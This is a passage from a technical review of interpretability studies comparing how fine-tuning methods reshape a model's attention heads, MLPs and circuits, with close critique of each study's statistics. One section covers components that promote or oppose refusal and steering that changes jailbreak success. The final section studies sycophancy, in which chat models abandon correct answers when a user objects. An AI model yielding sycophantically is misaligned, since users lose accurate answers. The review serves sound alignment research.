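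In Gemma, SFT and ORPO gave all ten tested components similar effects, between +0.24 and +0.47. These effects add up to well over 100%, so they overlap. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ranking on resampled prompts, its average correlation with the original was only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, so which component ranks first under these methods means little. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the correlation was 0.93. The leading MLP in that model opposed refusal, another promoted it (+0.25), and no tested head had an effect larger than 0.09 in either direction.

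Qwen's rankings were stable under all three methods, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90, and MLPs ranked highest under each. The strongest head under ORPO had an effect of +0.19, less than half that of the leading MLP.

In all three models trained with reasoning-augmented SFT, the leading component is an MLP, but it strongly promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen. MLPs also lead in five of the six other models. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that reasoning-augmented SFT produces a distinct type of circuit.

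### The same head with a shrinking effect

Llama's head 25 comes closest in this study to recurring across training methods. Its effect was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning-augmented SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. The paper gives the layer, layer 30, only for the first figure, but the comparison makes sense only if all three figures refer to the same head. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the weakening effect as a shift of influence from attention heads to MLPs.

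Another possibility is that the head did not change. The effect is measured as a fraction of the gap in L between harmful and harmless prompts, and a model that refuses more firmly may have a wider gap. Suppose that replacing the head's output raises L by 3.3 in all three models, and that the gap is 10 after SFT, 16.5 after reasoning-augmented SFT and 22 after ORPO. The effects are then exactly −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15. This pattern is plausible because the ORPO model resisted harmful requests best. Reporting the gaps, or comparing models with the same refusal rate, would show whether the head's influence had declined.

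It is also unclear whether any of the three methods created the head's role, because the researchers did not run the component search on the base models. The head opposes refusal after three different kinds of training, so it may well have done something similar before any of them, as with the heads that Chen and colleagues found in both the base and the tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

The search covered a small part of each network. In Llama, it covered five layers, which contain 160 of the model's 1,024 heads, and the researchers measured exact effects for only five of those heads. The first step also favours late layers, where the residual stream already contains the decision to refuse. Replacing the stream there changes the outcome wherever the decision came from. The search would therefore have missed any heads that recognise a harmful request much earlier.

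Steering results suggest that these late layers were not the best places to look. Adding the refusal direction to Gemma's activations in layers 22 to 26, where the direction was strongest relative to the overall activation, cut the attack success rate on the reasoning-trained model from 36.0% to 17.2%. Doing the same in the five layers with the largest patching effects cut the rate only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Steering one late head in Gemma's SFT and ORPO models made little difference. When the researchers steered head 25 in the SFT version of Llama, the model in one example just repeated the question at a steering strength of zero, which should have changed nothing. The procedure itself probably disrupted the model, so this test doesn't show what role the head plays.

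These results come from one training run for each method and model. Resampling the prompts shows how much the ranking depends on the prompts, but not how much it would change with a different random seed in training. Even without retraining, two test runs of one Gemma checkpoint gave different refusal results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

*OI-Bench* (2026) compares how DPO and PPO, two methods missing from this study, change attention in individual heads. The task is multiple choice with an injected option that tries to influence the model's answer. DPO concentrated the change in a smaller set of heads, while PPO weakened attention more evenly across many heads in the deep layers. This is a direct sign that the number of affected heads can depend on the method. But it describes only where heads attend, and Jain, Yost and Abdullah's earlier study of agreeable characters showed that the head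 whose attention shifts most can have almost no effect on behaviour.

### Six methods on three instruction-tuned models

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods but did not test attention heads. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO, using versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers.

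KTO learns from separate answers marked good or bad, so it does not need pairs. DPO and SimPO both compare a preferred answer c with a rejected one r. They minimise −log σ(m), but define the margin m differently:

DPO: m = β[log π(c)/π₀(c) − log π(r)/π₀(r)]

SimPO: m = β[mean log π(c) − mean log π(r)] − γ

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and "mean" is an average over tokens. DPO therefore rewards a change relative to the starting model, while SimPO does not use a reference model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) makes the same distinction in its comparison of training methods.

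To find where each model represents preferences, Sinha and colleagues took the final-token activation for a preferred answer and subtracted the one for the rejected answer. They then tested whether a probe could distinguish these differences from the same differences with their signs reversed. High accuracy means that a single direction separates preferred answers from rejected ones. The table gives the results for Llama, along with the learning rate, the score on MT-Bench (a test of open-ended answers, marked out of 10) and a measure of feature activity discussed below.

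| Method | Learning rate | MT-Bench | Probe accuracy | Best layer | Feature activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.33 | 84.4% | 11 | 39.7 |
| PPO | 0.000003 | 6.23 | 84.7% | 11 | – |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | 6.62 | 84.6% | 11 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 6.45 | 80.3% | 13 | 47.5 |
| GRPO | 0.000001 | 6.36 | 94.6% | 13 | 47.7 |
| KTO | 0.0000005 | 6.31 | 95.8% | 24 | 158.9 |
| ORPO | 0.000005 | 2.12 | 78.6% | 25 | 169.7 |

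KTO and GRPO made preferences easier for probes to detect in all three models. PPO and SimPO left probe accuracy almost unchanged. DPO and ORPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. The paper calls these patterns the methods' distinct "signatures".

The lower probe accuracy after ORPO may simply reflect damage to the model. A badly damaged model is likely to represent preferences less clearly, whichever method damaged it. After ORPO, Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, which could explain these drops. In SmolLM3, where the score barely moved (4.84 to 4.70), ORPO did not reduce probe accuracy.

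The other five methods changed the average MT-Bench score by at most 0.3 points in any model, so there is little change in behaviour to explain. SimPO's "preservation" of the original model might only mean that it trained the model very little. Its learning rate was low for LoRA, which needed a higher rate than full fine-tuning in Loos and Eberle's experiments.

Another possible explanation for KTO's high accuracy is that good and bad answers are easier to tell apart in the data used to probe it. The researchers took each probe's answers from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the training method, and only KTO used the version with separately labelled answers. Running the untrained model on the same answers would settle this, but the paper gives only one baseline per model. The paper attributes the high accuracy to KTO penalising bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones,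 but the listed settings weight both equally.

GRPO's result is harder to dismiss, because PPO used the same version of the data and stayed at the baseline. DPO and SimPO shared their data, learning rate and LoRA settings, but only DPO lowered probe accuracy in Llama and Qwen. These two comparisons are the best controlled in the study, and they suggest that the objective can change how a model represents preferences. However, DPO trained on shorter texts than SimPO, and each comparison relies on single training runs. The paper attributes DPO's lower accuracy to its direct use of pairwise differences in log-probability, but SimPO uses such differences too, so this cannot be the whole reason.

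### What sparse autoencoders add

A probe tests for one chosen distinction. A sparse autoencoder, the tool with which OpenAI found its assistant persona feature, instead approximates an activation h as a sum of learned features:

h ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ + b,

where each dⱼ is a learned direction, fⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training keeps only a few features active at a time, here an average of 64 per token, in the hope that each will correspond to a recognisable concept.

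Sinha and colleagues chose one highly active "anchor" feature in each starting model and measured its activity after each kind of training. ORPO greatly reduced the feature's activity in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM3. One feature per model is weak evidence about preferences in general. The stated dictionary size of 4,096 features is also inconsistent with anchor numbers such as 6,910 and 15,132.

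They also trained a separate autoencoder for most of the tuned models, at the layer where the probe worked best. In Llama, KTO and ORPO produced about four times as much total feature activity as the other methods. The paper takes this as a sign that they concentrate preferences in a few strong features, but the difference probably comes from comparing different layers. KTO's best layer in Llama was 24 and the untrained model's was 11. Activity rises with the layer in the paper's table, and activations in the residual stream usually grow from layer to layer. In Qwen, where both best layers were 24, the figures were 599.7 for KTO and 572.5 for the untrained model. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each refusal direction by the average size of the activations at its layer.

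### Crosscoders and features that only seem new

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. In the standard design, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examine, each feature has one activity but two directions:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

If a feature's base direction has zero length, the crosscoder uses the feature only to describe the chat model, and researchers have interpreted such features as concepts that fine-tuning introduced. If both directions are long but point different ways, fine-tuning seems to have rotated the feature. If the tuned direction is shorter than the base direction, fine-tuning seems to have weakened the feature.

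Sinha and colleagues found that, by these measures, all six methods kept most of the original features. They report that DPO rotated many shared features, ORPO weakened them, and PPO and SimPO mostly preserved them. KTO also shared many features with the starting model, but kept information about preferences easy to read.

The layers in this comparison again varied along with the method. In Llama, the crosscoders used layers 10 to 12 for PPO and SimPO, 12 to 14 for DPO and GRPO, 23 to 25 for KTO and 24 to 26 for ORPO. The cut-off for sorting features varied too. Features were sorted by the tuned direction's share of the two directions' combined length, so a feature with a length of 4 in the starting model and 6 in the tuned model has a share of 0.6. In Llama, this feature would count as unique to the tuned model under DPO, where the cut-off was 0.50, but not under ORPO, where it was 0.78.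 About 95% of the features in these crosscoders were inactive by the end of training. For KTO and ORPO in Llama, the crosscoders explained 71% and 69% of the variance in the starting model's activations, below the paper's minimum of 75%.

Crosscoders can also show differences between models that don't exist. Minder and colleagues trace this to two faults in the L1 penalty, a common way of keeping features sparse. The penalty for each feature is its activity multiplied by the combined length of its two directions.

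The first is complete shrinkage. As a simplified example, suppose that a feature always has an activity of 1 and that its true strength in one model is s. The crosscoder picks a length d that minimises

(s − d)² + λd.

The best length is d = s − λ/2, where s is the feature's strength, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 2, a strength of 10 in the chat model gives a length of 9, but a strength of 1 in the base model gives a length of 0. The feature therefore looks unique to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

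The second fault is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder can describe a shared concept with one feature for the chat model and a different feature, or a combination of features, for the base model. The L1 penalty can be the same as for a single shared feature, in which case it doesn't favor the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

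To detect these faults, they calculated how much of each apparently new feature would best help to explain the base model's activations. They did this separately for the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. A large contribution to the missed part suggests shrinkage, and a large contribution to the reconstructed part suggests decoupling. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder classified as unique to the chat model failed this check.

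A different sparsity rule largely removed the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the most active features per batch and does not penalise length. Minder and colleagues then tested whether the remaining features mattered by adding features to the base model's activations, passing the result through the later layers of the chat model, and comparing its predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. Near the start of the reply, the half of the features that seemed most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Sinha and colleagues also limited the number of active features in their crosscoders, but they kept an L1 penalty and report no comparable check for false differences.

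About 40% of the features that the better crosscoder identified as unique to the chat model were active mainly on the tokens that mark conversation turns. Replacing the base model's activations at only those tokens brought its predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did. This fits Loos and Eberle's finding about fixed tokens in the prompt.

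Even the improved crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or an old one became active in new places, as may have happened with OpenAI's assistant persona direction.

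## Training one model on mathematics with different methods

Mathematics is a convenient subject for comparing SFT with RL because an automatic check of the final answer can supply the scores that RL needs. Researchers can therefore train copies of one model by both methods on the same questions. Circuits are also easier to trace in mathematics, since tracing requires two prompts that differ in one respect and a clear measure of how the output changes. For example, "61 − 45 =" and "61 + 45 =" differ by one symbol and each has one correct continuation, whereas a helpful reply to a request for advice could begin in many ways.

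Training on mathematics reveals little about style and helpfulness. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it is friendly or curt, so the reward does not directly favor changes to the heads behind an assistant's manner. In three of the four main studies below, the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so it had that manner before the experiment began. These studies can help show whether different methods act on the same heads, but those heads may have little to do with style.

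### Heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared individual heads in the most detail. They report that training for mathematical reasoning brings new, specialised heads into use, and that SFT adds more of them than GRPO does.

They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it by SFT and by GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of problems with worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They also ran GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For comparison, they examined a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by distillation, which is SFT on a larger model's answers.

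They extracted circuits every 100 training steps, as follows:

1. Take a competition problem and two openings for its answer, one typical of the starting model ("To solve this problem, we'll") and one typical of a reasoning model ("Okay, so I have this problem"). Treat the opening in the examined model's own manner as the clean version and the other as the corrupted version.
2. Score each edge between components much as Owusu and colleagues did for anchoring, by multiplying the change in its signal between the two versions by the sensitivity of the model's predictions to that signal.
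3. Keep the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, then remove those below a threshold of 0.1 and any component left without edges.
4. Count a head as "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

The starting model's circuit contained 56 of its 336 heads. The table shows how many heads each kind of training added.

| Training | Emergent heads | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
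| Distillation by DeepSeek | 32 | Early to middle layers |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math | 34 | Middle to late layers |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math | 19 | Spread across layers |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 | Spread across layers |

During SFT, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most stayed to the end. During GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The GRPO circuit at step 2,500 had only one emergent head, so the 19 in the table probably include every head that appeared at any checkpoint.

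The methods differed less in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where GRPO added many heads in early to middle layers after step 500, much as SFT did. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama started out weaker at mathematics and had more to learn. The learning rate may also explain the contrast in Qwen, since it was 40 times higher for SFT than for the main GRPO run. SFT added more heads to Qwen than GRPO did, but it made the model worse overall. The first 200 steps of GRPO on GSM8K raised the model's score on the MATH test from 56% to about 67%.

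The paper names five emergent heads for each kind of training. Head 8 of layer 0 and head 1 of layer 5 are among those named for SFT and both GRPO runs. Emergent heads can only come from the 280 outside the starting circuit, so three random sets of 34, 19 and 20 would have on average 34 × 19 × 20 / 280², or about 0.16, heads in common, well below the two found here. But SFT and GRPO on OpenR1-Math alone would share about 2.3 heads by chance, so without the complete lists we can't tell whether those two methods overlap more than random sets would.

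### Why a new head may not be new

The threshold makes it easy to mistake a small change for a new head. Suppose one head's strongest edge scores 0.09 before training and 0.11 after, while another's rises from 0.11 to 0.50. Only the first counts as emergent, although the second changed much more. Almost any training could push the first head over the threshold, so it could appear on the list for every method.

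Park and colleagues also calculate a graded measure of change,

E = (importance after − importance before) / (importance after + importance before),

but they compute importance only from edges that pass the threshold. If we use the edge scores as importances, the first head's starting value counts as zero, which gives it the maximum E of 1. The second head gets (0.50 − 0.11)/(0.50 + 0.11), or 0.64.

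The choice of prompts creates a larger problem. Because each model's own opening is the clean version, the starting and trained models have different clean prompts, and a head could enter the circuit for that reason alone. Park and colleagues' results show that this can happen, since turning off thinking mode in Qwen3-8B brought many more heads into the circuit without changing the weights. Tracing the starting model's circuit with the trained model's prompts would separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

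The two versions of each prompt also differ in how the answer opens, not in whether its mathematics is correct. The "reasoning heads" that the method finds could therefore affect how the model starts an answer rather than its ability to solve the problem. That would make them more relevant to style than their name suggests, but the study does not test this.

Park and colleagues tested whether the heads mattered by setting the outputs of about five to ten heads at a time to zero. The table shows scores on AIME and on AMC, an easier competition.

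| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | None | 30.0% | 66.2% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6% | 59.0% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | Only in the starting circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Distilled, 7B | None | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Distilled, 7B | Emergent | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Distilled, 7B | Only in the starting circuit | 53.3% | 83.1% |
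| Distilled, 7B | From a circuit for trivia questions | 50.0% | 79.5% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the small model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is a difference of one problem. On AMC, removing heads that the distilled model's circuit no longer included lowered the score more than removing the emergent heads did. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME score by four problems. These results do not support a special role for emergent heads.

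Removing the heads that emerged during SFT had a much larger effect, reducing scores on AIME, AMC and MATH almost to zero. But the scores before removal (13.3% on AIME and 38.5% on AMC) are the starting model's, so the researchers seem to have removed the heads from that model. If so, the model already depended on these heads before SFT, and training can't have created their function.

Setting a head's output to zero is also a harsh test, because it removes both the part that varies with the input and the average part, which later layers may rely on as a constant. In a pilot test on the small distilled model, Park and colleagues replaced the outputs with their averages instead. Doing this to five emergent heads lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, and so did doing it to five starting-circuit heads.

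They also tried strengthening and weakening heads that had emerged during GRPO on GSM8K. Both changes lowered the starting model's AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%, and both raised its MATH score, from 56% to 60.2% when the heads were strengthened and 63.0% when they were weakened. If these heads supported a particular skill, we would expect the two changes to have opposite effects. The model is sensitive to changes in these heads, but it is hard to say what they contribute.

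### How much of the old circuit remains

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied what training removes from a circuit. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, not mathematics, and traced its circuits on chemistry questions. Like mathematics problems, these have checkable answers, so the study has the same advantages as work on mathematics, and its task is equally unlike style.

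Most of the methods described so far score heads one at a time. This study searches for a whole set at once by learning a mask, a number m between 0 and 1 for each head. Every question has a partner that differs in one respect, such as the molecule or the order of the answers. As the model reads the original question, each head's output becomes

ã = (1 − m)a + m a′,

where a is the head's normal output and a′ is its output on the partner question. The search adjusts the masks to minimise

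−log P(the partner's answer) + λ Σ m.

The first term rewards masks that make the model give the partner's answer, and the second penalizes each selected head by λ. For example, suppose the correct answer is B in the original question and D in the partner. The goal is to find the fewest heads whose outputs from the partner run change the model's answer from B to D. If λ is 0.01, adding a head improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of D by more than 0.01. During the search, the mask values move towards 0 or 1, and the heads whose values end at 1 form the circuit.

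This method can find heads that work only in combination. But if two heads do the same job, the circuit needs only one and the search could select either, so two searches on the same model may produce different circuits. The overlap between repeated searches on one model would therefore be a useful baseline for comparing models.

The model has 576 heads. The final column below is simple arithmetic, using the formula for the overlap between random sets.

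| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of all heads | Starting heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 297 | 51.6% | – | – |
| After SFT | About 265 | 46.0% | 52% | 46% |
| After RL | About 296 | 51.4% | 68% | 51% |

A random set of 265 heads would include about 137 of the 297 starting heads (297 × 265 / 576), or 46%. The SFT circuit included about 154, only 18 more. The difference is probably not due to chance, since the overlap between random sets of this size typically varies by about six heads. The RL circuit included about 202, compared with 153 expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is the largest overlap possible for the circuit sizes, SFT scores about 0.14 and RL about 0.34. If the searches tend to select heads from the same layers in every model, the true chance levels are higher and both scores are lower.

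A circuit containing half the model's heads also doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning acts on a few heads. The circuits reproduced the full models' performance, with faithfulness scores of 1.02 for the starting model, 1.04 after SFT and 1.12 after RL. But these scores are impressive only if a random half of the heads would score much lower, and the study reports no such comparison.

The retention figures vary. For the runs that learned the new task best, the paper also gives retention of 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL after two passes through the data. RL's figure was 69.8% after the first pass, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues take the rise as a sign that continued RL may restore parts of the circuit. The rise is about eight heads, and differences between searches could explain it.

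Neither SFT nor RL mainly changed the heads the starting model relied on most. The correlation between a head's importance and the change in its mask was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL, and neither is clearly different from zero. Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch between change and importance for layers.

The circuits also come from the task the models were learning, while the tests for forgetting covered other abilities, including common sense and instruction following. So keeping more of a chemistry circuit does not alone explain why a model still follows instructions.

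### When RL comes after SFT

Rojas Nunez and colleagues interpret their results as showing that RL preserves circuits better than SFT. But in their methods section, they describe training the model first with SFT and then with RL. If they did this for the reported comparison, RL must have restored at least 48 heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, rather than preserved them, since the overlap with the starting circuit rose from 154 heads after SFT to 202 after RL. Training in both stages would also help explain why the RL model's predictions differed more from the starting model's than the SFT model's did.

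Studies of weight changes disagree about whether RL reverses the effects of SFT. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) presents evidence that it partly does. When the researchers replaced the main directions in an RL-trained model's weight matrices with those from the earlier SFT model, the benefits of RL disappeared. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that RL changed the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model much less than the preceding SFT on mathematics had, and concludes that RL is unlikely to reverse a large shift.

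*GRRR* (2026) splits the total weight change into an SFT part and the part that RL adds:

ΔW = (W_SFT − W_base) + (W_RL − W_SFT).

It compares the rotations that the two parts produce, using cosine similarity. If RL reversed SFT, the similarity would be close to −1. It was close to zero or slightly negative, so RL mostly changed the weights in directions unrelated to the SFT change. RL could still have restored some heads, because a small weight change can be enough to move a head back into a circuit.

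When the researchers trained SFT and RL versions separately from the same base model, the two updates were much more similar than those between a developer's successive checkpoints. Comparing successive checkpoints can therefore understate how similar SFT and RL are when both start from the same model. The similarity is some evidence that the two methods have a shared effect, but it describes whole weight matrices and does not identify any heads.

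### Which matrices SFT and GRPO change

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on the same school mathematics questions with SFT and, separately, with GRPO. SFT trained the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while GRPO had it write its own and rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. The starting model had already been trained with RL on tasks with checkable answers, so neither run shows how its method affects a base model.

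Rajani and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP matrix changed during training, using a normalised root of the sum of squared changes. Under both methods, the query and key matrices of the middle layers changed most. SFT also changed the middle-layer MLPs more than the early ones. Because the value and output matrices changed less, the researchers suggest that training may teach heads to attend to different tokens but pass on the same kind of information.

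The query and key matrices changed only modestly more than the others, though. Under GRPO, the changes ranged from about 0.00105 to 0.0014, so the most altered matrix changed about a third more than the least altered one. Each of these matrices also contains the weights of all 32 heads in its layer. The measurement is therefore no evidence that GRPO concentrated on a few heads.

SFT changed the matrices by about 0.04 to 0.07, roughly 40 to 50 times as much as GRPO did, which is why the title compares GRPO to a scalpel and SFT to a hammer. But SFT's learning rate was also 50 times higher, which could account for most of the difference. Rajani and colleagues point this out and say that GRPO became unstable at higher rates.

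*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compared SFT and RL with the same learning rate and amount of data, and SFT still changed the weights more. Removing a small part of the SFT update slightly improved performance, while removing more and more of the RL update steadily reduced it. So RL seems to make smaller changes for reasons besides the learning rate, which is consistent with the many unchanged weights that Mukherjee and colleagues found. But the ratio of 40 to 50 is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

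Rajani and colleagues then tested whether the most altered matrices were enough to produce the gains from SFT. They repeated SFT while training only the queries and keys, and again while freezing the middle-layer MLPs. IFEval comes closest to measuring helpfulness of the tests in the table, and its column gives the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval |
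|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 80% | 62% | 68% |
| GRPO | 40% | 78% | 59% | 47% |
| SFT, one pass | 32% | 73% | 57% | 22% |
| SFT, three passes | 42% | 56% | 58% | 33% |
| SFT, queries and keys only | 34% | 78% | 56% | 26% |
| SFT, middle-layer MLPs frozen | 42% | 64% | 57% | 36% |

Training only the queries and keys, the matrices that had changed the most, produced no gain on MATH-500, although full SFT raised the score by seven points. It was still enough to cause the side effect, lowering the IFEval score to 26%, below the score after three passes of full SFT. Freezing the middle-layer MLPs, which the researchers had hoped would protect factual knowledge, kept the gain on MATH-500 but did not improve the MMLU score.

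These results show that training on mathematics can make an assistant less helpful under both methods. GRPO's loss of 21 points on IFEval is large, even though its effect on knowledge was small. Part of the loss may come from the answer format. The researchers tested the models with the training system prompt, which asked for written reasoning before the answer. A model that had learned to reason at length could break an instruction about length or wording while trying to obey it.

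### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

The studies above compare training objectives. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the objective the same and varies which parameters training can change. It compares full fine-tuning, LoRA, AdaLoRA (which distributes the rank unevenly across matrices during training) and IA3 (which only rescales certain activations). The tasks are simple arithmetic, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions.

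Wang and colleagues also chose tasks that the models did badly on before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues had found that fine-tuning kept an existing circuit and added to it, but their base model could already track entities fairly well. Wang and colleagues argue that a model with little ability at a task may have to change its circuit more. Their main model, the base model Pythia-1.4B, correctly answered 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning and the largest LoRA raised this to similar levels, 79.2% and 80.5%.

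The researchers traced circuits at successive checkpoints with the same kind of edge scores that Park and colleagues used, and kept the top 5% of edges. They define the change rate as

rate = (1/n) Σ (items changed between consecutive checkpoints) / (items in the first circuit) × 100%.

The items are either nodes (attention heads and MLPs) or edges. If a circuit starts with 100 nodes and 12, 6 and 3 of them change over three intervals, the average is 7 nodes per interval, so the rate is 7%.

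For addition, sequences and least common multiples, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and both rates fell as accuracy improved. Edges also changed more than nodes under AdaLoRA, IA3 and full fine-tuning. IA3 had the lowest rates, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its small number of trainable weights. LoRA and full fine-tuning followed very similar courses. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by rearranging connections between existing components.

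Edges change more than nodes partly because of how the method counts nodes. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has ten edges and training replaces nine, the method counts nine changed edges but no changed node. The higher rate of change for edges is therefore compatible with reuse of the same heads, but it doesn't show that those heads still have the same function.

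Similar rates also don't show that two methods change the same components. Suppose LoRA and full fine-tuning each add ten heads to a circuit, drawn from the same 200 outside it. Their change rates would be identical whether they shared all ten heads or none, and if the heads were chosen at random, they would share 0.5 heads on average. There is some reason to expect differences, because LoRA often adds strong new directions to a weight matrix and full fine-tuning rarely does, even when the two reach similar scores.

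Wang and colleagues measured how much circuits overlapped between tasks, but not between training methods. Of the 100 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction, 51 were also in the top 100 for multiplication and division, and 42 were in the top 100 for sequences. The same count for LoRA and full fine-tuning would show whether the two methods produced similar circuits, especially if it were compared with the count for two LoRA runs with different random seeds.

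The researchers tested whether changes in edges could guide further training. They fine-tuned a model once, found the five layers whose edges had changed most, and trained it again with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. As a control, they gave five random layers the higher rank, so both versions had the same number of trainable weights. The guided version scored 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, and the control scored 77.5%. On sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%, but on multiplication and division they differed by only half a point.

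This suggests that the changes in edges are useful for deciding where to train, at least for arithmetic. However, for most tasks the guided version also used a higher learning rate in the chosen layers. If the control used the ordinary rate throughout, that difference could explain part of the gain.

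## Training only selected heads

Developers can also fine-tune only a few heads and freeze the rest of the model. If those heads are mainly responsible for a behaviour, training them should change it about as much as training the whole model does, and more than training the same number of random heads. The comparison with random heads is more informative, because even 32 heads of a 7-billion-parameter model contain 67 million weights, and training almost any 67 million weights might change the behaviour.

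### Pinpoint tuning against sycophancy

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tried this on the kind of sycophancy that Genadi and colleagues later probed, in which a chat model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Their method, pinpoint tuning, first ranks the heads by path patching. The researchers run a prompt that ends "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They then replace one head's output at the last token with its output from a prompt that says "I do think that's right" instead, and hold the other heads' outputs fixed. The head's score is the relative change in

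F = y(Apologies) / [y(Apologies) + y(Yes)],

where y is the model's normalised score for each opening word. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, patching the strongest head lowered F by 5.1%, and only about 4% of heads had a notable effect. Ablating the top-ranked heads one after another cut the rate at which the model apologised from 100% to 18%.

The researchers then trained the top 32 heads in models with about 7 billion parameters, the top 64 in models with 13 to 14 billion and the top 192 in models with 70 to 72 billion. In the two smaller Llama models, they updated each chosen head's query, key, value and output matrices. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, where neighbouring heads share keys and values, they updated only the queries and outputs. They froze all the MLPs. The training dialogues showed an assistant defending its correct answers and admitting its mistakes.

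The table compares training only selected heads with full SFT on the same data. The first three columns of figures give the share of correct answers the model kept after an objection, and the last three give accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

| Model | Kept: before | Kept: full SFT | Kept: chosen heads | Maths: before | Maths: full SFT | Maths: chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
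| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 24.7% | 14.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 18.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% | 33.9% | 25.3% | 35.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 23.7% | 86.1% | 91.3% | 49.5% | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 78.5% | 84.7% | 42.6% | 32.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen-72B | 42.8% | 89.1% | 89.6% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |

Training 3% to 4% of the heads was therefore enough to match full SFT. It did better in some models partly because full SFT reduced their accuracy. In Llama-2-13B, full SFT cut accuracy before any objection from 49.0% to 34.3%. In Qwen-72B, where full SFT left mathematics intact, the two methods performed almost equally. The settings also differed, with pinpoint tuning of the Llama models running for twice as many steps and, according to the paper's appendix, at twice the learning rate.

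Chen and colleagues also trained random sets of 64 heads in Llama-2-13B. Over five draws, these models kept an average of 74.1% of their correct answers, 12.7 points fewer than with the chosen heads. The untrained model kept only 18.9%, so training random heads produced 81% of the improvement that training the chosen heads did. Overlap explains little of this, because a random set would contain only two or three of the chosen 64, and training the eight highest-ranked heads alone reached 37.5%. The ranking does help, since training the top 32 heads reached 76.8%, slightly more than training 64 random ones. It roughly halves the number of heads that need training, but random heads would have helped far less if sycophancy depended on the chosen heads alone.

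Pinpoint tuning also had little effect on another kind of agreement, how often the model's answers matched the user's stated view on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The rate fell from 83.5% to 81.3%. Full SFT produced a similar drop, to 80.7%, so the small effect may be due to the narrow training data rather than the choice of heads.

### Choosing heads for each task

*LOFIT*, by Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), gives training much less to work with. It adds one learned vector to the output of each chosen head and leaves every weight in the model alone. The method has two steps:

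1. Multiply each number in a head's output z by its own trainable factor, so that z becomes (1 + A)z, with a penalty that keeps most of the factors near 1. Choose the heads with the largest A.
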